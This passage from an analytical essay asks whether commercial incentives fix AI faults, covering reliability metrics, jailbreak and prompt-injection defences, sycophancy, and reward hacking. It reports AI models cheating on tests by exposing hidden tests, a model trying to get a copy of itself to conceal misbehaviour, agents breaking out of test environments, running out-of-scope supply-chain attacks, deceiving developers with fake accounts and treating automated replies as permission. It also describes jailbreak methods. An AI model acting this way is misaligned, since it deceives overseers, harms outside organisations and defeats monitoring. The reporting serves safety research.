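They measure these with twelve metrics, designed to be as independent as possible of how often the agent succeeds. For example, if an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.04. Two agents with the same 60% overall success rate can therefore have very different consistency. If one always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100, its user can learn which jobs to give it,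 but if the other has a 60% chance on every task, its user has to check everything.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

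Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate, but reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. The separate measures moved very differently:

| Property | Change in recent models |
|---|---|
| Calibration: confidence that matches accuracy | Noticeably better, especially in Claude models |
| Obeying rules during customer service | Markedly better, though wrong charges and refunds remain common among the violations |
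| Coping with reworded requests | Modestly better, with large differences between models |
| Succeeding or failing consistently | Little better |
| Discrimination: being more confident in successes than in failures | Better on customer service, no better or even worse on research tasks |

Agents coped well with failing tools, but perhaps only because the test was too easy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Greater capability therefore won't necessarily make models more consistent, and might make them less so.

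Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent. But they argue that current agents are nowhere near that point and that developers will keep giving agents harder tasks as they improve. Their evidence has limits. They tested each benchmark with a single agent design and used a language model to judge safety. They also turned off, where they could, the setting that makes a model's answers vary, which might make the agents look more consistent than they are in use.

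Customers don't always demand reliability. A programmer who reviews a coding assistant's suggestions can tolerate many bad ones, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why these assistants became popular despite their faults. An agent that issues refunds without supervision has nobody to catch its errors. A 90% success rate may be enough to sell the assistant but far too low for the refund agent. American aviation rules aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which is much closer to the standard Critch's million operations would need.

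### Long tasks at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, summarises progress with a measure called the time horizon. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the method:

1. People with the right skills attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of each task.
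3. AI models attempt the same tasks without a time limit.
4. METR estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Task length is measured by the time a person needs, not the time the model takes. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was about 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had published. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's statement that this was similar to past models and below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A model could therefore set a record at 50% without improving at 80%.

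METR's explanation is that the success rate of Opus 4.5 falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. A curve of the usual shape through both points is

odds of success = (289 ÷ task length in minutes)^0.585

On this curve, Opus 4.5 completes about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour ones. Its horizon is about 7 minutes at 90% success and 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is unreliable because it lies far from the two points that determine the curve, but it illustrates how quickly the task length shrinks as the required success rate rises.

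The 80% horizon does not directly measure consistency. A model that completes 80% of half-hour tasks might always fail the same fifth of them, or might fail any of them at random. A flat curve could also mean that the time a task takes people poorly predicts how hard it is for an AI system.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has since increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Newer models also have much longer 50% horizons, around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so 27 minutes is no longer a good estimate of the best models' 80% horizon. The comparison is still a reason not to treat longer 50% horizons as progress in reliability.

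### What outside research contributed

Companies seem to have made most of the reductions in hallucination. They have the models, the computing power and the users' complaints. Outside researchers have contributed most clearly to measuring and explaining hallucination. Kalai's theory grew out of his earlier work with Vempala, who had support from the US National Science Foundation. Other researchers had already studied penalties for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question and using it in mainstream tests.

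Outsiders also corrected the tests. A separate group of researchers found errors in 24 of the customer-service benchmark's original 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, the agents' measured calibration improved, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, helped pay for the Princeton work, and OpenAI and Google provided computing credits. This is safety-minded funding going to a fault that customers already complain about. Calibration and safety improved most, so Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies deliberately trained their models for them, but they can't confirm this without seeing the training methods. Consistency and discrimination may have improved less because they are harder to train for, or because companies haven't yet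 tried. If companies haven't tried, publishing a measure could be enough to make them start, and outside researchers would gain little by competing with them to fix the problem.

Better measures of reliability can also have the effect Dai fears. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could improve an agent's reliability scores without fixing what causes its failures, and could use good scores to justify releasing it too early.

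## What industry has achieved on jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden output, and other people suffer if it helps somebody build a weapon or commit fraud. A prompt injection harms the customer using the AI. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker can make an AI agent leak its user's private data, delete files or send emails the user never approved.

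If companies respond mainly to customers, we should expect them to work much harder on prompt injection than on jailbreaks. A defence against jailbreaks mainly protects people who aren't customers, and it uses computing power and annoys paying users whenever it refuses an innocent request. In the earlier formula for a profitable fix, the share of the harm that falls on customers is close to one for prompt injection and close to zero for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks do harm customers. For example, a shop with a chatbot on its website loses business if a visitor gets the chatbot to insult people, but it has no particular stake in whether the same model will explain how to make a nerve agent.

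By late 2026, companies had built their strongest defences against jailbreaks that seek help with biological and chemical weapons, while OpenAI had said that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented defence against jailbreaks is described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. One harmful answer is of limited use to a non-expert who wants to make a weapon, because they need help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

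Their defence works as follows:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model writes example questions and answers of both kinds. Other programs reword them, translate them and add known jailbreaks.
3. The researchers train two classifiers on these examples. One checks what the user writes and the other checks what the model writes.
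4. The second classifier scores an answer while the model is still producing it, and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. Participants could earn up to $15,000 by getting the protected model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent roughly 4,700 hours on it (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and nobody got more than six answers with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's.

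The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues trained an improved version and tested it automatically on jailbreaks it hadn't seen in training. The classifiers raised the share of these attempts that the model refused from 14% to more than 95%. They also made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running it. However, the 4,700 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they don't show how well the improved version would resist determined people.

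A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that more testing had found serious weaknesses in the earlier design. Four jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours' work each, got answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The team changed the design so that a classifier reads each answer together with the question. To save compute, they then had a lightweight classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In the final version, the first check reads the protected model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute, and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges.

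The table compares the four designs. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
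| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If a service handles ten million requests a day, the final version refuses about 5,000 of them, rightly or wrongly, compared with 38,000 at the 0.38% rate that Sharma and colleagues reported.

The gain in security is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. So the final version is probably harder to break than the earlier design, but the test can't show that it is harder to break than the two designs in between. The paid attackers also weren't the best available. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed substantial effort and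 automated tools.

Attacks that break a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had got past the earlier design. Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two results worried them because it suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers the score less.

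### Government tests of safeguards

Anthropic wrote its own test questions and chose the attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacks the systems of several companies. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Some safeguards had nonetheless become much harder to break. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke one in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the other took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. It measured only whether the models complied, so the answers may have been inaccurate or unusable by a novice.

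Progress outside biology was much more limited, and the institute gives two reasons. Companies often add a separate monitoring model that covers only one kind of misuse, and categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block because doing so affects fewer honest customers. Protection could also be uneven within a category, and models answered some forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

Hacking is a harder case, because a company testing its own network asks for much the same help as a criminal breaking into somebody else's. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious hacking request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. According to the security company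 Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released in July 2026. Some took only hours, but the testers had inside access that ordinary attackers lack.

OpenAI reports a large improvement since then. In its own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, described in *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to new ways of training the model itself. It also makes Astra refuse more readily when an account looks risky, which reduces the inconvenience for other users.

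A successful jailbreak can also give an attacker more capability than before. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. The institute tested these models without the safeguards in the public versions. A company could block four fifths of the jailbreaks that used to work and still leave the public in more danger, if each remaining one gives an attacker a much more capable model.

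### Differences between companies

The UK institute found that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. Model capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, which is consistent with the weak link between scale and jailbreak resistance in newer models.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four companies' models in the same way and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each one to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack tried, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either at an estimated cost below $14,000. It broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

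FAR.AI's result is consistent with the institute's success against GPT-5.6. FAR.AI measured what an attacker could do on a limited budget, while the institute's experts had inside access and were testing versions that OpenAI was still changing. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also announced an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. The best safeguards make an attack expensive, which will stop many people, but a well-funded government could probably afford one.

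Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't fix flaws in copies that other people hold. The institute reports early evidence that leaving dangerous material out of the training data can help, but it is unclear how well this works in practice. In August 2026 the security company F5 reported in *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* that open models were catching up with closed ones in capability, while the gap in security stayed the same.

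An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job. Making Claude ten times harder to jailbreak therefore does little good if an attacker can get the same help from Grok for $300, but it does more when Claude can do something dangerous that no weakly protected model can. The institute calls the resulting delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can prepare. It estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a strong defence on the leading models alone might delay attackers by about that long.

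The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has put similar reasoning into a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores from zero to three: how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The capability score matters most and limits the overall rating. It is zero if the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, so a jailbreak's score can fall over time because weakly protected models have improved. The forum still considers such a flaw worth fixing. It was taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advised against using it before then.

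### How published defences against prompt injection fared

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues thought those tests were too easy, because the original researchers had reused old attacks or used little computing power to look for new ones, whereas a real attacker studies the defence and adapts to it.

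When the team did the same, it broke most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences that restate or mark the user's instructions had let through as little as 1% of attacks in a standard test, but let through more than 95% of the team's attacks. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three separate filters, including a commercial one from Google, failed more than 90% of the time, and the most resistant filter failed 71% of the time. The team also held a competition with over 500 participants, who together succeeded on every one of a selected set of cases, compared with 69% for an automated attack.

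These results show that the original tests were misleading, but they don't measure the risk to an ordinary customer. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. They mostly tested each defence alone, whereas companies combine several and watch for attacks. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers, though combining several filters didn't stop their own attacks.

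The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that prompt injections were succeeding less often over time as developers got better at training models to resist them. It also reported less encouraging test results for more sophisticated attacks.

### OpenAI's browser agent

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes how OpenAI protects ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it hopes to keep making attacks harder and more expensive. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers* (Nolan, 2025) reported that this admission raised doubts about whether agents could ever work safely on the open web.

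OpenAI trained a language model to attack its Atlas agent in simulation and learn from each attempt. The model found kinds of attack that OpenAI's human testers had missed and outside reports had not included. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and released the improved version to all Atlas users.

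OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, check its confirmation requests carefully, and give it narrow instructions. Following this advice reduces the damage from an attack but gives up some of the convenience that makes people want an agent, so customers who want both safety and convenience will accept some risk.

Most customers may never notice the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 10,000 items an agent reads contains an attack, and that 1% of attacks succeed. A customer whose agent reads 1,000 items a day would be successfully attacked about once in 1,000 days. With a million such customers, there would be about 1,000 successful attacks every day, but few customers would have a reason to leave. If attackers adapted and succeeded 95% of the time, as they did against some of the published defences, the same customer would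 be successfully attacked every ten or eleven days and would probably stop using the agent. A company therefore has a strong incentive to keep ordinary attackers from succeeding often, but a weaker one to prevent the rare attacks that still succeed.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives no figures for this, so customers can't tell from it whether attacks on Astra succeed half as often or a tenth as often.

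### Why the customer's problem is harder

A defence has to recognise what it should block. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and few customers have a good reason to want them, so a classifier can detect and block that kind of content without annoying many people.

Prompt injections contain no comparable content for a filter to look for. An instruction to delete a file can be worded identically whether it comes from the user or an attacker. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks didn't look harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block much ordinary work. Hacking requests are more like prompt injection in this respect than like requests about nerve agents, because whether they are harmful depends on who is asking and why.

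So even if the market does favor fixing faults that hurt customers, prompt injection can remain less solved than weapons jailbreaks. This weakens the simplest advice to researchers, which is to skip problems that companies have a strong incentive to fix, because that incentive shows that a company will try to fix a fault but is little evidence that it can.

However, the comparison is rough because the jailbreak tests measure how long it takes to find an attack that works across a whole field, while the prompt injection tests measure how often individual attacks succeed. No experiment has measured both on the same scale.

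### Who produced the defences

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team developed the first classifiers under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. Customers weren't asking for safeguards against making weapons, so ordinary demand doesn't explain the work. But Sharma and colleagues wrote that their goal was to enable "the wide deployment of LLMs with advanced scientific capabilities". Once a company has decided that it needs a safeguard before selling such a model, the safeguard has commercial value, and so does making it cheaper. That may be why Cunningham and colleagues put so much effort into reducing cost and needless refusals. Wei Dai worries about this effect, since a good defence against a visible danger lets a company release a more powerful model.

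A company that expects officials to examine its safeguards before a release also has a reason to improve them, even if no customer cares. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both working with government on a repeatable process for releasing models, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

FAR.AI's results could help separate these causes from customer demand. All four companies sell general-purpose models to much the same customers, so if customer demand drove jailbreak defences, the four models should be similarly protected, but two were far weaker than the others. Staff's safety motives don't fully explain the difference either, because Google has a large group of safety researchers and its model was one of the weak ones. Four models are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits the UK institute's view that how much effort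 each company chooses to put into defences matters most.

OpenAI's work on Atlas fits the commercial explanation better. Its own staff did the work to protect a commercial product, and attacks would have harmed its users. A safety researcher outside the company would struggle to compete, because OpenAI's automated attacker could learn from the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

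Outsiders contributed more to finding weaknesses than to building defences. Anthropic's testers included HackerOne participants, the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI. Nasr's team included researchers at ETH Zürich and Northeastern University as well as at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The final classifier needed so little compute because it read the model's internal activity, a method that goes back to research Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio published in 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

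Researchers outside the leading companies can also work on getting known defences adopted. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards that includes only defences AI developers already use in their products. A company that falls below the standard could copy its competitors, so it is unlikely to need a new kind of classifier.

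## Flattery, cheating on tasks and unauthorised actions in commercial models

Companies want to stop prompt injection but don't know how to do so completely. They have less incentive to reduce sycophancy, because many customers like flattery. Customers have little reason to want an agent that cheats on its tasks or exceeds its permissions, but training an agent to persist can encourage both behaviours.

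### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

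OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

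Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the reward that comes from feedback, then

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × feedback

| Share of the reward from feedback | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
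| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours flattery once feedback makes up more than a third of the reward. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points to that share would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would produce a model that flatters. In OpenAI's early assessment, each of its changes had likewise looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model flatter users.

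OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. The results of its automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this "the wrong call".

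The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both depended on users' approval. People who give flattery a thumbs-up in the training data will probably do the same in a trial.

Within two days of the full release, early use and user feedback led OpenAI to act. It changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. Pressure from users can therefore work very quickly when flattery is blatant. A less flattering model might have won the same approval in the trial but drawn too few complaints to be withdrawn.

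OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users went well. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

### Whether people prefer flattering answers

Controlled experiments suggest that the users in OpenAI's trial weren't unusual. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in a sycophantic model's abilities and thought it more moral. The study also found that sycophantic answers could distort people's judgement. The researchers warned that companies may have an incentive to build such models if people trust and prefer them.

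In a later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI system, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic system, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random. The order of the systems and the topics discussed made no significant difference.

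People who chose the sycophantic system tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging system were more likely to say its advice was objective.

The 45% who chose a neutral or challenging system are a large potential market, so a company might do well by offering a more candid assistant. But a company with only one default personality would lose more people by making it challenging than by making it flattering, at least if short conversations predict what people keep using. Earlier experiments in the same paper found that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time, which a short conversation wouldn't reveal. Because that harm comes late and customers may never connect it with the chatbot, it meets few of the conditions under which a market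 rewards safety.

Some customers notice when a chatbot flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions of ChatGPT, found complaints that the model's praise was annoying and its evaluations worthless. Some people lost motivation when they realised their confidence was based on flattery. Others welcomed the validation, and some said it improved their mental health. Only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, though people may stop trusting a chatbot without writing about it.

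Companies would also have some trouble removing sycophancy even if every customer wanted them to. Anthropic's automated researchers closed less than a third of the gap when they worked on sycophancy. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the way users phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is, so a model can do well on one set of test questions and still flatter people who write differently.

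Outside researchers therefore have more to contribute on mild or delayed harms than on the kind of flattery that embarrassed OpenAI. An experiment following people for months could show whether a flattering assistant leaves them worse off. A company has less reason to run one if it suspects that flattery helps it keep users.

### Cheating in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

Since customers dislike it, reward hacking should be declining if commercial pressure can fix it. By mid-2026 it evidently wasn't.

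METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on the software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

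METR's estimate of how capable Sol is depends heavily on how it treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Task length at which Sol succeeds half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

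The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. A model that solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails two has a success rate of 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the tester ignores those five attempts. With Sol, discarding the cheating left METR without any data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of Sol's three results a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models.

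Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released months earlier. A buyer comparing the two models, or a government trying to judge how dangerous Sol is, would want to know which number describes the work Sol will do without cheating.

METR warns that the wording of a task and the instructions around it can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it measured may not match what customers see. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute provide some support. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

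In OpenAI's own tests, its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

METR gives a reason for that caution. It found Sol's misbehaviour fairly reassuring in one respect, because the model cheated openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already seen Sol try to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Developers such as OpenAI also report that their models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

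### Why the cheating persists

One explanation is that companies create the problem during training, which they can't inspect closely enough. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If an environment has a loophole, the model earns a reward for exploiting it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that environments with loopholes, or with tasks that nobody can complete honestly, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

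Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt at a task succeeds 30% of the time and a way of cheating succeeds 90% of the time. A monitor catches cheating with probability d, and a detected cheat earns nothing. Cheating then earns an average reward of

0.9 × (1 − d)

This is more than the 0.3 from honest work unless the monitor catches over two thirds of the cheating. If the task were impossible to complete honestly, an honest attempt would score zero, and cheating would score higher at any detection rate below 100%. Taking away a point for each detected cheat would lower the detection rate needed to deter cheating on the impossible task to about 47%. But the model could then score higher by learning to hide its cheating. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it now uses in risky training environments to avoid teaching models to evade it.

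Anthropic discovered only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on tasks, and it has been building tools to find such problems since then. In February 2026 it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to pile caveats onto its answers, which raised a reward meant to encourage honesty.

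By the spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as loopholes, broken tasks and wrong settings. Afterwards, human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to avoid these failures, but it was also racing to produce the next model.

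To find out what effect the loopholes could have, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments known to be open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. The same model before this training and several models that Anthropic sells didn't misbehave to the same degree.

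The experiment is good evidence that training on loopholes can cause severe misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim that its work in the spring is a major reason its commercial models behave better, because nobody knows how many loopholes the models would have learned from without that work. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of severe misbehaviour.

The market may also be rewarding behaviour close to this fault. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when it hits an obstacle, and one that has learned to get past obstacles by any means will look better in many tests than one that reports it is stuck. Anthropic observes that cybersecurity tests in particular favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and it now asks the organisations that test its models to confirm first that each task is solvable.

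### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In 2026, this behaviour began to affect people outside the companies. In July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests in which somebody had mistakenly left the internet connection open. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics and opened files that weren't public, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

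The UK AI Security Institute ran agents on one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and was running it without its usual safeguards against hacking.

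The institute then ran this kind of test in a simulation. It gave OpenAI's models a security task with a defined scope and recorded how often they made supply-chain attacks on simulated software projects outside that scope. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build into their own systems, so one success can reach many victims. The institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

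| Model | Share of runs with a completed supply-chain attack outside the scope |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | 29.2% |

Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

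Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person might have refused, so the rate could be lower under close supervision. The rate could also differ on real systems, because Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. The institute thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

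OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. It found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket. The two tests used different tasks, so both results can be right. OpenAI later clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training Astra and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. A company that has just suffered an incident will naturally train and test its next model on similar situations, and the model may improve there without becoming more careful elsewhere. The UK institute, whose own method draws on past incidents, says that finding new kinds of failure before they happen is still an open technical problem.

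### What the companies did, and when

Some of the response came before the incidents. In early April 2026 Anthropic judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences were improving. It redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers to similar work, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Customers and potential shareholders care about security, so this was partly an ordinary business decision, but an expensive one to make without a public failure prompting it.

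That effort missed the outside tests in which the July incidents occurred. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the records of its own and outside tests, after the fact. It started the investigation that uncovered the three break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Without a failure at a competitor, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the break-ins.

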